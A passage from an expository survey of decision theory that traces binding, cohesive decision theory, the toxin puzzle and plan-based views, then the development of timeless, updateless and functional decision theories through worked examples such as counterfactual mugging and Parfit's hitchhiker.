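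The principle needs an exception for deviant rules. For example, a rule might tell agents to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. Its terrible advice affects only agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts.

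"Binding" could mean that Eve has an extra option, besides taking or refusing a piece, that settles all her later choices. Or it could mean that she has extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans. The philosopher Pruss seems to have something like willpower in mind when he recommends treating such problems as a choice between strategies and then sticking to the chosen strategy no matter what.

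Meacham argues that the principle has to be about extra options, because willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows CDT or EDT. If the agent plans to do what the theory will recommend at each step, the plan changes nothing. If it plans to do something else, it can't carry out the plan without violating the theory.

Meacham makes the idea of extra options exact by representing the agent's situation as a tree of decisions. At every branching point, he adds one binding act for each comprehensive strategy. Performing a binding act takes the agent directly to the outcome it would have reached by following that strategy from then on.

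In a tree like this, CDT and EDT are both self-recommending, meaning that each theory ranks what its followers do among the best options. The agent's first decision includes an act corresponding to every strategy, and the theory tells it to perform the best of these. An EDT agent binds itself to taking one transparent box before it sees inside, and Eve binds herself to stopping after some finite number of pieces. According to the Binding Principle, we can disregard the cases in which CDT and EDT fail to recommend themselves, because those cases only involve agents without these binding acts.

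The principle would also excuse CDT in the case of the man who spends four hours walking back and forth between Damascus and Aleppo, since he could bind himself to one city. But it helps EDT more than CDT. An EDT agent that can bind itself avoids its losses in the transparent-box and baseball examples, whereas a CDT agent that can do so still gets only \$1,000 from a predictor who examined its prospects before it was born. Causal theorists who adopt the principle to avoid the charge of self-rejection would therefore lose some of their best replies to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

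### Meacham's objections

Meacham mainly objects that giving an agent binding acts changes the problem. If CDT leads Eve to disaster when she can only take or refuse each piece, it is no defense that she would have done well in some other situation.

Meacham compares the principle to an earlier defense of CDT that used mixed acts, in which an agent lets a chance device, such as a coin, choose for it. Some causal theorists concluded that CDT's instability in Damascus doesn't matter, because it disappears if the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Meacham answers that people don't generally have access to such devices, and that a theory restricted to agents who do would be much less interesting. An unpredictable coin is desirable, but so is omniscience, and nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad advice to agents who aren't omniscient.

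The Binding Principle may seem plausible because it resembles a weaker claim based on the idea that "ought" implies "can". The weaker claim is that if no rule could avoid some bad result without binding, it would be unfair to count that result against a particular rule. Meacham accepts this claim. He denies that it answers the objection to CDT or EDT, because Eve would stay in the Garden if she followed certain other rules, even if she couldn't bind herself.

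This part of the argument needs more than a rule that would keep Eve in the Garden. "Take a hundred pieces and then stop" is such a rule, and Arntzenius and colleagues know that she could follow it. They say that following it would be irrational at piece 101, when she could have a little more apple without losing anything. To answer them, Meacham needs a rule that gives plausible advice about what Eve should do at that moment.

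### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's candidate is cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset. Let $CS$ be the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a certain comprehensive strategy. Let $ic$ and $iu$ be the agent's initial credences and utilities, and let the $w_i$ be the possible ways the world could be. The cohesive expected utility of the strategy is

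$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

The colon is a placeholder, like the "if" in the general formula for expected utility, so the theory has an evidential version and a causal one. The agent should perform the act prescribed by a strategy that maximizes this sum. If no strategy maximizes it, as in Eve's case, the agent may use one that comes very close to the upper limit.

The cohesive expected utility of stopping after a hundred pieces is $1 - 1/2^{100}$, and that of taking every piece is −9. The theory therefore permits Eve to refuse piece 101, even though taking it would add a tiny amount to her total. But it doesn't require her to stop, because for any piece that Satan offers, some excellent strategy includes taking it and stopping later. If she keeps switching to a slightly greedier strategy, she could take the whole apple without ever breaking the rule.

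This version also departs from the usual form of a decision theory, because its advice depends on what the agent used to believe and want. Meacham gives a second version that depends only on the agent's present state:

$$CoEU_2(CS) = \sum_i cr(ic_i) \sum_j ic_i(w_j : CS)\; u(w_j)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's current utility function, and $cr(ic_i)$ is its current credence that its initial credences were $ic_i$. An agent that has forgotten its initial credences can still use this formula by averaging over what they might have been. If its values have changed, it pursues the new ones. The second version also fits Meacham's definition of self-recommendation, which assumes that a rule's recommendations depend only on current credences, utilities and options.

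Several people have objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable given its current credences, not its initial ones. Meacham answers that what the agent has learned does affect its choice, because a comprehensive strategy can prescribe different acts for different current credences. The agent uses its initial credences only to rank strategies. He adds that anyone who defines "reasonable" as maximizing current expected utility is assuming that the standard theory is right. That is a fair reply, but a critic could say the same about using initial credences. Meacham accepts that we have to choose between the rules by how plausible their advice is overall.

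Some of the advice is implausible. For example, the evidential version recommends choosing an empty transparent box, and cohesive decision theory recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar even though she expects to drink there.

Meacham also sketches a "global" version, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent and ranks these assignments by the credences anyone ought to have before getting any evidence. Eve's advisors could use it to coordinate from their separate cubicles. But it is demanding. Because of a pattern he can't influence, advisor 37 must turn down a piece that would certainly benefit Eve.

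### The toxin puzzle

Philosophers had looked for alternatives to the standard theory long before this, mostly by thinking about intentions. Their usual test case comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone \$1 million to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if they have it, the money will be in their bank account by 10 a.m. tomorrow. They don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

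They can foresee that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend to do something while expecting to change one's mind. The billionaire's terms rule out binding oneself with outside incentives, such as a contract to give everything to a hated political party if one doesn't drink. They also rule out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the details. So the puzzle tests whether a rational agent can get the benefits of a commitment without any binding device.

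Kavka thinks that most people could not win the money. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. Here the money gives a person a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

Two assumptions create the problem. The first is that it is rational to intend an act only if one expects performing it to be rational. The second is that whether performing it is rational depends on how one ranks the options when the time comes. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent opponents of the view that an ordinary agent can't win. Both keep the first assumption and reject the second.

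Gauthier had earlier defended "constrained maximizers", people who cooperate with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit them more. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) extends the idea to commitments in general. In a passage quoted in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022), Gauthier says it can be rational to commit oneself to an act and then consider only options compatible with the commitment, provided one's life goes better than it would have gone with no commitment at all. Suppose that in the toxin puzzle a day of illness is as bad as losing \$10,000. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is worth \$990,000, and making no commitment is worth nothing, so a rational person can intend to drink, and does drink.

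The same condition separates assurances from threats. Suppose two farmers agree that one will help with the other's harvest this month and get help in return next month. The farmer who received help first should keep the promise if the whole exchange is better than no deal. But carrying out a threat after it has failed usually leaves a person worse off than if they had never made it. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes the view, it is never rational to act on an intention when one expects that result, so it is never rational to form the intention either.

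Gauthier's condition gives different advice from cohesive decision theory when a commitment turns out badly. Suppose an agent has committed to taking only one transparent box, and sees that the box is empty. Keeping the commitment would give it nothing, and with no commitment it would have had \$1,000, so Gauthier's condition lets it take both boxes. That seems sensible, but Meacham's predictor leaves the box empty for agents that would take one box only if they saw the million in it. Such an agent therefore gets \$1,000, while one that would take the box even if it were empty very probably gets \$1,000,000.

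Others complain that Gauthier's condition is still too demanding. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who has become disposed to ignore threats, and who would have died some time ago without this disposition. Someone else now threatens to blow this person up unless they hand over a coconut. The disposition has made their life go better, so Gauthier's view implies that they should refuse and die. This case resembles the toxin puzzle, since the benefit is in the past and only the harm remains. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises.

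McClennen proposes "resolute choice", in which an agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because it has adopted that plan. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and picks the best plan it will actually follow, as Strotz's consumer does when he cannot precommit. In the toxin puzzle, the sophisticated agent gets nothing, and the resolute agent gets the million and drinks the toxin. One objection, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that this kind of resolution understates our agency when the time comes to act, as though the agent were a machine locked into its plan.

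Michael Bratman starts from the needs of people with limited time and attention. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) points out that we often settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later, which helps us coordinate with ourselves and others. Plans couldn't do this if we constantly reopened them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he therefore argues that it can be rational to stick to an intention without deliberating again, if this comes from habits of reconsideration that serve us well. But he wants to avoid "rule-worship", following a useful rule even when we can see that breaking it would be better.

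The MIT notes give Bratman's further test, the no-regret condition. At the end of the plan, the agent must be glad if it stuck to the plan and sorry if it didn't. Someone who resolved to stop after one glass of wine will probably pass this test the next morning, but someone who drank the toxin will not, because they will have been ill for nothing. So Bratman's approach supports resisting many temptations but not drinking the toxin.

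| Theory | What settles whether a later act is rational | Does it rely on an earlier plan or commitment? | Does the agent drink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Expected utility at the time of the act | No | No |
| Cohesive decision theory | The best strategy by initial credences | No | Yes, if a strategy of drinking makes the intention likely enough |
| Gauthier | Whether life goes better than with no commitment | Yes | Yes |
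| McClennen | The best plan when the agent adopted it | Yes | Yes |
| Bratman | Good habits of reconsideration, and no regret at the end of the plan | Yes | No |

Cohesive decision theory is the only one of these alternatives that applies to an agent who has never made a plan. Meacham counts this in its favor, since it requires no more willpower or foresight than standard theories do. In Satan's Apple, if Eve has planned to stop after a hundred pieces, the other alternatives require her to stop, at least under certain conditions, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits it.

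### Judging each choice on its own

Hedden's *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013) defends the opposite view, that a disastrous sequence of choices needn't involve any irrationality. One of its examples is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young leftist who expects to be a rightist by middle age. He can sign a contract now to donate \$50,000 of his inheritance to left-wing causes when he is 60. At 60, he will be able to give \$50,000 to right-wing causes. At both ages he would rather give nothing than make both donations, which would cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the donation available to him then, whatever he does at the other age, so he makes both.

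Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between the young man and the old one. When both prisoners defect, people don't usually conclude that either was irrational, and Hedden thinks we should treat the stages of one person's life the same way.

Hedden's argument depends on what counts as an option. If a hiker could wade across a raging creek but seriously doubts it, it would be strange to call the hiker irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that a person's options must be things they can do and believe they can do, and that which options they have must depend only on their beliefs and desires. He argues that only the decisions a person can make at a given moment meet these conditions. A sequence of acts spread over forty years does not, so it is a mistake to say that the nobleman ought not to have performed it. We can only ask whether he made a bad decision at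 some point.

Whether he was rational depends on what he believed. If he correctly thought that he could settle both donations in his youth, it was irrational to decide only about the first. But if he thought that he couldn't control his older self, each decision was rational when he made it. Each was also rational if he resolved never to make the second donation, wrongly expected to keep this resolution, and reconsidered at 60.

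Hedden mentions the possible response that rationality itself requires the ability to bind oneself by deciding. The fault would then lie in the agent's lack of this ability, not in its preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that lacking the ability is a defect of rationality.

If Hedden is right, Eve's expulsion doesn't show that CDT gave her bad advice about any piece. But the argument from reflective stability concerns a single decision, what rule to adopt now, so it doesn't have to evaluate sequences. Hedden can agree that a CDT agent should install a one-boxing rule this afternoon if it can, and still deny that this makes two-boxing irrational tomorrow. Someone who uses self-rejection as an objection to CDT must therefore explain why the earlier judgment has authority over the later choice, and the agent's total losses don't explain that.

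Eve's case also raises doubts about some older arguments that do rely on losses. Suppose someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. A trader can charge them for a series of swaps that ends with the pie they started with. Many philosophers conclude from this "money pump" that circular preferences are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that Eve is open to similar exploitation, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. She prefers one piece to none, two to one, and so on without end, but this series approaches taking every piece, which is worse than taking none.

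Bartha and his coauthors consider whether binding or a better model of deliberation could rescue Eve. In one model, she assigns each piece a probability that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. She raises the probability if taking the piece looks better and lowers it if refusing does. They prove that her deliberation can settle only when every probability is 0 or 1. For example, she might be certain that she would refuse piece 101 and every piece after it. But taking piece 101 would still look better to her, and its probability stays at 0 only because the model never changes a probability of 0. They conclude that if solutions like these fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

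Schwarz (2025), however, argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent should sometimes keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported but its later evidence doesn't. One reason is that dropping them would expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept separately but that together guarantee a loss. Schwarz defends the view that such considerations bear on what it is rational to believe. This view conflicts with judging each moment's beliefs in isolation, but it doesn't follow that a past plan gives an agent a reason to act.

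DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies Hedden's view to the transparent boxes. The agent before seeing the boxes and the agent after seeing them are in effect two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one, it should. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later agent or oblige it to comply, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni argues that when people follow through on everyday plans, such as going to the gym, they do so because their earlier resolve changed what they later want. It is hard to imagine resolve strong enough to make someone feel worse for taking an extra \$1,000 in plain sight.

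DiGiovanni accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself beforehand that ignoring the observation is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the recommendations of the theories popular on LessWrong, a forum whose topics include updateless decision theory, but describes the disputed choices as cooperation with one's past self. On that account, the agent who leaves the \$1,000 behind has a reason to do so, but it doesn't come from decision theory.

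## How did the criterion lead to updateless and functional decision theories?

One can look for a rule whose followers never need to bind themselves, without debating whether that need is a fault. From 2009 on, researchers at MIRI and contributors to LessWrong developed several theories in roughly this way, by finding a case in which a follower of the best theory so far would want to rewrite itself and then building the rewrite into the theory. The ideas didn't appear in print in this logical order. People on LessWrong were discussing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory before the 2010 manuscript that sets it out.

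### Timeless decision theory

Nozick challenged one-boxers to say what difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the smoking lesion could justify taking one box but still smoking. Yudkowsky starts from this challenge and answers that a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to taking one box, but not to giving up smoking.

Advance commitments also cause trouble for EDT. In an example called Newcomb's Soda, each participant in a study drinks one of two sodas, chosen at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other a desire for vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda will later receive \$1,000,000. The participants then pick an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra \$1,000. In the past, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. The evidential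 expected values are:

| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Commit before drinking | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |
| Choose after drinking | \$900,000 | \$101,000 |

A commitment made before drinking is no evidence about which soda the agent will get, so EDT recommends committing to vanilla. After the agent drinks, however, EDT recommends chocolate. An EDT agent that foresees this would pay up to \$1,000 to bind itself to vanilla.

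Yudkowsky wanted a theory whose agents take one box and eat vanilla, because CDT and EDT agents would commit to these choices beforehand. Of four friends who answered both puzzles, three took one box and all four settled on vanilla. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that one-boxers needn't be following EDT.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) gets both results because its causal model treats the decision as the output of a computation, rather than as a physical act, as CDT's does. Anything else that runs or accurately predicts the same computation also depends on that output. When a TDT agent considers taking one box, it therefore supposes that the predictor foresaw this. But which soda the agent was given doesn't depend on the computation's output, so the agent eats vanilla ice cream.

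The manuscript's abstract claims that a CDT or EDT agent able to modify itself, given the choice between staying as it is and imitating a TDT agent, will imitate one "on a large class of problems". This restriction is Yudkowsky's version of the fairness assumption, and it limits the claim to "decision-determined" problems, in which the only decisions that matter are ones the agent actually faces. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, at least if the predictor doesn't penalize randomizing, but the Alphabetical Box is not.

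The claim also compares only two options. Yudkowsky concedes that a CDT agent might prefer "some third algorithm", and son-of-CDT is such an algorithm. Unlike a TDT agent, it takes both boxes from any predictor that examined the agent before the rewrite. So a CDT agent that can choose any algorithm would replace CDT, but not with TDT. Getting to TDT requires a separate argument that the agent should take one box from those earlier predictors too.

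Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Gloria, who knows how each possible disposition would fare in any decision-determined problem and always acts on the best one. No agent does systematically better than Gloria on these problems, and Gloria never wishes for a different disposition. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not that Gloria is rational, which Yudkowsky explicitly does not claim at that stage.

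### Counterfactual mugging

A TDT agent that updates on its observations before choosing can still want to rewrite itself. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March 19, 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent \$100 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

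Before the toss, the expected values of the two policies are:

- pay if asked: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = \$45
- refuse if asked: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = \$0

Nesov's own sums are \$100 and \$10,000, which make paying worth \$4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs \$10 and brings nothing in return, since the agent will never get the \$100 or meet Omega again.

An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract that fines it heavily for refusing to pay. But in *Counterfactual Mugging* the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. It has no chance to bind or rewrite itself beforehand, so it will pay only if its existing decision rule requires it.

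CDT and EDT tell the agent to refuse. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined, and mentions an argument by Yudkowsky for paying if such offers keep coming. TDT improves on CDT by letting the agent recognize that Omega's prediction depends on its computation, but this alone is not enough to make it pay in a single game. The prediction makes a difference only after heads, and an agent that has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses. If it had known about the game before the toss, it would have paid up to \$45 to bind itself to paying.

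The policy doesn't affect the chance of tails, which is one half. How much the agent gets after heads depends on what it would do after tails, as in Weatherson's game with the demon, but an agent that updates on tails no longer counts that effect. The obvious fix is to stop updating when ranking options. If the agent always ranks policies by the probabilities it had before the toss, its ranking stays the same afterward, so it has no reason to guard against later changing how it ranks them.

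*Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, gives a practical reason for wanting reflective stability. An AI system whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A system that already made the choices it would have planned to make would not have that incentive.

An agent that doesn't update depends heavily on its earlier probabilities. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines another being, No-mega, who pays people \$10,000 if they would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, and both offer a prize of \$100, as Omega does in the smaller version of the game. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $45(1-p)$, and refusing is worth $100p$. Paying is better only if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 31%.

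Another commenter asks why an agent standing in front of Omega should care about probabilities it no longer believes. Updateless theorists can answer that an agent that cared would have done better on average. But that average is calculated using the earlier probabilities, so this answer won't persuade anyone who thinks the agent should choose by its present ones.

### Updateless decision theory

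Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looks best according to its prior (the probabilities it started with), whatever it has observed since.

Dai asks what an AI's decision algorithm should be, given that the AI can read its own source code. Call the algorithm $S$ and suppose it receives an input $X$, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data. If $S$ returns $Y$, then any program that runs $S$, or a logically equivalent algorithm, on $X$ also gets $Y$. Dai treats the physical world as such a program, with $S$ embedded in it, perhaps in several places.

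McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule for this version, now known as UDT 1.0. On receiving $X$, the algorithm returns the output $Y$ that maximizes

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\; U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a complete account of how the programs that might be the world would run, and $U(E)$ is its utility. $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm returned $Y$ on input $X$. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition".

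The input $X$ specifies which of the algorithm's outputs is being chosen. The rule never discards the possibilities in which the algorithm receives some other input, so in the counterfactual mugging, heads keeps a probability of one half even when the input is "the coin landed tails". If Omega's prediction is sure to match the output, paying has an expected utility of \$45 and refusing has an expected utility of zero, so UDT 1.0 pays.

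If Omega is less reliable, whether UDT 1.0 pays depends on how much paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. If paying raises it by $d$, then paying is worth $0.5 \times 100d - 0.5 \times 10 = 50d - 5$ more than refusing, so UDT 1.0 pays whenever $d$ is above 0.1.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite its name. In another example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. If the first ball is red, the best answer for the second draw is 4/9, which is also what an ordinary Bayesian would say. UDT 1.0 reaches this answer by finding the response to seeing one red ball that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might appear.

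Dai leaves the mathematical intuition unexplained and calls reasoning under uncertainty about logic and mathematics an open problem. So the formula specifies how to use beliefs about the consequences of an algorithm's output, but not how to form them.

### From single outputs to whole policies

UDT 1.0 chooses one output at a time. Dai had assumed it would still arrive at the best overall policy, because it accounts for logical connections between instances of the algorithm, but then found an apparent counterexample. The revised rule appeared in February 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

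A game with colored buttons shows the problem. Somebody copies an agent and puts one copy in a red room and the other in a green room. Each copy can press a red or a green button, and they can't communicate. Each gets \$10 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise.

Under UDT 1.0, when the copy in the red room considers pressing its red button, it needs to know what this would imply about the output of the same algorithm in the green room. If it believes that the two outputs always match, both buttons look worthless. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to press either button, both of its own buttons are worth \$5. Either way it has to break a tie, and the other copy is in the same position. If the algorithm breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first button in alphabetical order, both copies press green and get nothing.

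UDT 1.1 evaluates functions from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, it finds the function $f^*$ that maximizes

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\; U(E)$$

and then returns $f^*(X)$ when it receives $X$. In the button game there are four such functions:

| In the red room | In the green room | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Press red | Press red | \$0 |
| Press red | Press green | \$10 |
| Press green | Press red | \$10 |
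| Press green | Press green | \$0 |

Two functions tie for best. The copies make the same calculation, which doesn't depend on the color of the room, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same function. They then apply it to different inputs and press different buttons.

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong without a tie. Suppose each copy gets \$100 if both press red, \$200 if both press green, and nothing if they press different buttons. A copy that is sure the other will press red does best by pressing red, even though both would do better with green. They can't get from \$100 to \$200 by improving one output at a time, because both outputs have to change together.

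Some readers deny that these examples refute UDT 1.0. They argue that its mathematical intuition could already contain the right beliefs about the other copy, for instance that it will press green in the green room. The copy in the red room would then press red and collect \$10. Critics call this cheating because it gives the intuition the answer in advance. At the least, it leaves the choice of policy to an unspecified part of UDT 1.0, whereas UDT 1.1 chooses the policy directly.

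McAllister notes that a UDT 1.1 agent that remembers $f^*$ never needs to calculate another expected utility. In effect, it begins by adopting the rule that an agent free to rewrite itself would want to install.

### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein identify two separate ideas in UDT. The first, policy selection, means choosing a policy and then doing what it prescribes for the observation one has made. The second, the logical counterfactual, describes what would happen if a decision algorithm had a certain output, including the effects on everything that depends on that algorithm.

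They illustrate policy selection with Counterfactual Blackmail, the simple version of the virus threat. In this version, the machine could have committed itself before the researcher obtained its code. The table gives the machine's losses by CDT's standards, in millions of dollars.

| | Judged before the researcher gets the code | Judged after the virus is out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if threatened | 100 | 100 |
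| Refuse if threatened | 0 | 150 |

An agent using ordinary CDT chooses by the right-hand column and pays. An agent using a version of CDT that selects policies chooses by the left-hand column, so it would refuse even if it observed that the virus was out. The researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

The machine acts as if it can't tell whether it is really observing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. The reply that an agent might be a simulation leads to similar behavior, but policy selection doesn't require the machine to be unsure which it is.

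Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection is never worse than conditioning on observations, because an agent that selects policies can always pick the policy of acting as though it had conditioned. This is true if policies are judged in advance. A causal theorist will reply that a machine facing an actual virus loses an extra \$50 million by refusing, and that this is the only comparison still relevant to its choice.

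Policy selection alone doesn't make a CDT agent cooperate with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. A CDT agent that selects policies also still pays in Retro Blackmail.

Logical counterfactuals are meant to repair this. CDT evaluates a choice by supposing that one player's physical act changes while the other's stays the same, which is impossible if they run the same algorithm. UDT instead compares what would happen if the algorithm returned "cooperate" or "defect". Both players would act on that output, so cooperating gives the better result. In Retro Blackmail, what the researcher learns from the original code and what the machine chooses depend on the same algorithm, so if it returned "refuse", the machine would never have faced the virus.

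This idea is hard to turn into a definition. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input, so supposing that it returns anything else contradicts a fact of logic. One approach adds logical connections to a causal diagram to show which parts of the world depend on the algorithm, but nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams. An exact copy of the algorithm clearly depends on it, though the copy may be hard to recognize if it is written in another programming language. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The diagram gives these figures only if it makes the opponent's move depend partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance.

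Another approach uses formal proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy and a proof in arithmetic that the outcome will occur if the agent's algorithm selects that policy. It stops at the first proof it finds and selects the policy in it. In Retro Blackmail, the procedure can prove that refusing leads to no loss, so it selects refusal without anyone having to specify where the copies of the algorithm are.

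The procedure can fail badly when it evaluates other algorithms. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and returning "High", "Medium" or "Low" would lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "Medium". In standard logic, a false assumption implies anything, so arithmetic also proves that if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore conclude that "Medium" is best. Soares and Fallenstein report that this error can't arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, provided arithmetic is consistent. If the procedure proved that it wouldn't select some policy, it would select that policy, which is a contradiction. They still consider the definition of logical counterfactuals unfinished.

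### Functional decision theory and self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares build on these ideas in functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that compute the same sum. Neither calculator influences the other, but if the sum had a different answer, both would display it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

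Let $P$ be the agent's probabilities, $G$ its model of what depends on what, and $x$ its observations. FDT recommends the act

$$\arg\max_a\; E\big[U \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = a)\big]$$

This formula applies the $do$ operation to the output of FDT, whereas CDT applies it to a physical act. The observation determines which output the agent varies, but the agent doesn't update $P$ on the observation, so the formula resembles UDT 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that varies whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, and that the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

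They argue for the theory with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which both CDT and EDT agents would want to bind themselves. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it will pay \$1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of \$1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay. They know this about themselves, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. The expected losses are:

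- would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = \$10,990
- would not pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = \$990,000

An FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. They make the same argument when they say that a correct theory should endorse its own use. They add that ad hoc commitments take foresight and can be expensive, while an FDT agent does what it would have committed to.

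They make a similar point about blackmail. In one version, a blackmailer who can predict the agent demands \$1,000 and threatens to publish something that would cost the agent \$1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then has an expected loss of \$900, compared with \$1,000 for paying, so FDT recommends refusing. An FDT agent that has already received the threat would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because by FDT's reckoning, an agent disposed to switch would receive more threats. They conclude that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems.

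Self-endorsement is secondary, however. In their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the primary case for FDT as its better performance in various dilemmas. They also say that the higher payoffs of FDT agents give the argument from commitment its "teeth", and they would plausibly endorse binding oneself if it were important for getting more utility. Schwarz's critical review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, also identifies the driving idea as the claim that we should judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent.

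If the argument from self-endorsement depends on comparing payoffs, causal theorists can answer it as they answer the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, by saying that FDT agents do better because they face better options.

But payoffs can't do all the work either. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion problem, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum actually protects them:

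| | Die if they chew gum | Die if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| People with the gene | 89% | 99% |
| People without the gene | 8% | 11% |

People who avoid gum mostly lack the gene, so they live much longer on average. A gum chewer with the gene may envy them, but has no reason to want their way of making decisions, because adopting it would only raise the chewer's own risk from 89% to 99%. Asking what agents would change about themselves therefore helps to separate payoffs due to a decision rule from payoffs due to an agent's circumstances, which simply comparing winners and losers doesn't do.

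### Other routes to similar theories

Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who wasn't trying to design a self-modifying machine, with independently discovering the idea behind logical counterfactuals. In a 2012 paper, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He keeps CDT's concern with causes but expands the causal model to include the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to the act. The predictor responds to that situation, so the prediction and the act have a common cause inside the agent. Spohn applies the same approach to the toxin puzzle. If this approach succeeds, one can accept one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning or supposing anything that contradicts logic.

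Before LessWrong existed, Joshua Von Korff had apparently devised a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. It is unclear whether he ever wrote it up.

Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to Gauthier and to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. The second attribution is generous, because Arntzenius and his coauthors don't think an earlier plan gives Eve a reason to refuse a piece of Satan's apple if she can't bind herself to it.

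Meacham's cohesive decision theory is much closer to UDT, and Soares and Fallenstein note the similarity. Because it compares whole strategies, it resembles UDT 1.1 more than UDT 1.0. But UDT evaluates strategies by what follows logically from the algorithm's output, and neither version of Meacham's theory does. The causal version therefore selects policies without using logical counterfactuals and would still defect against an exact copy.

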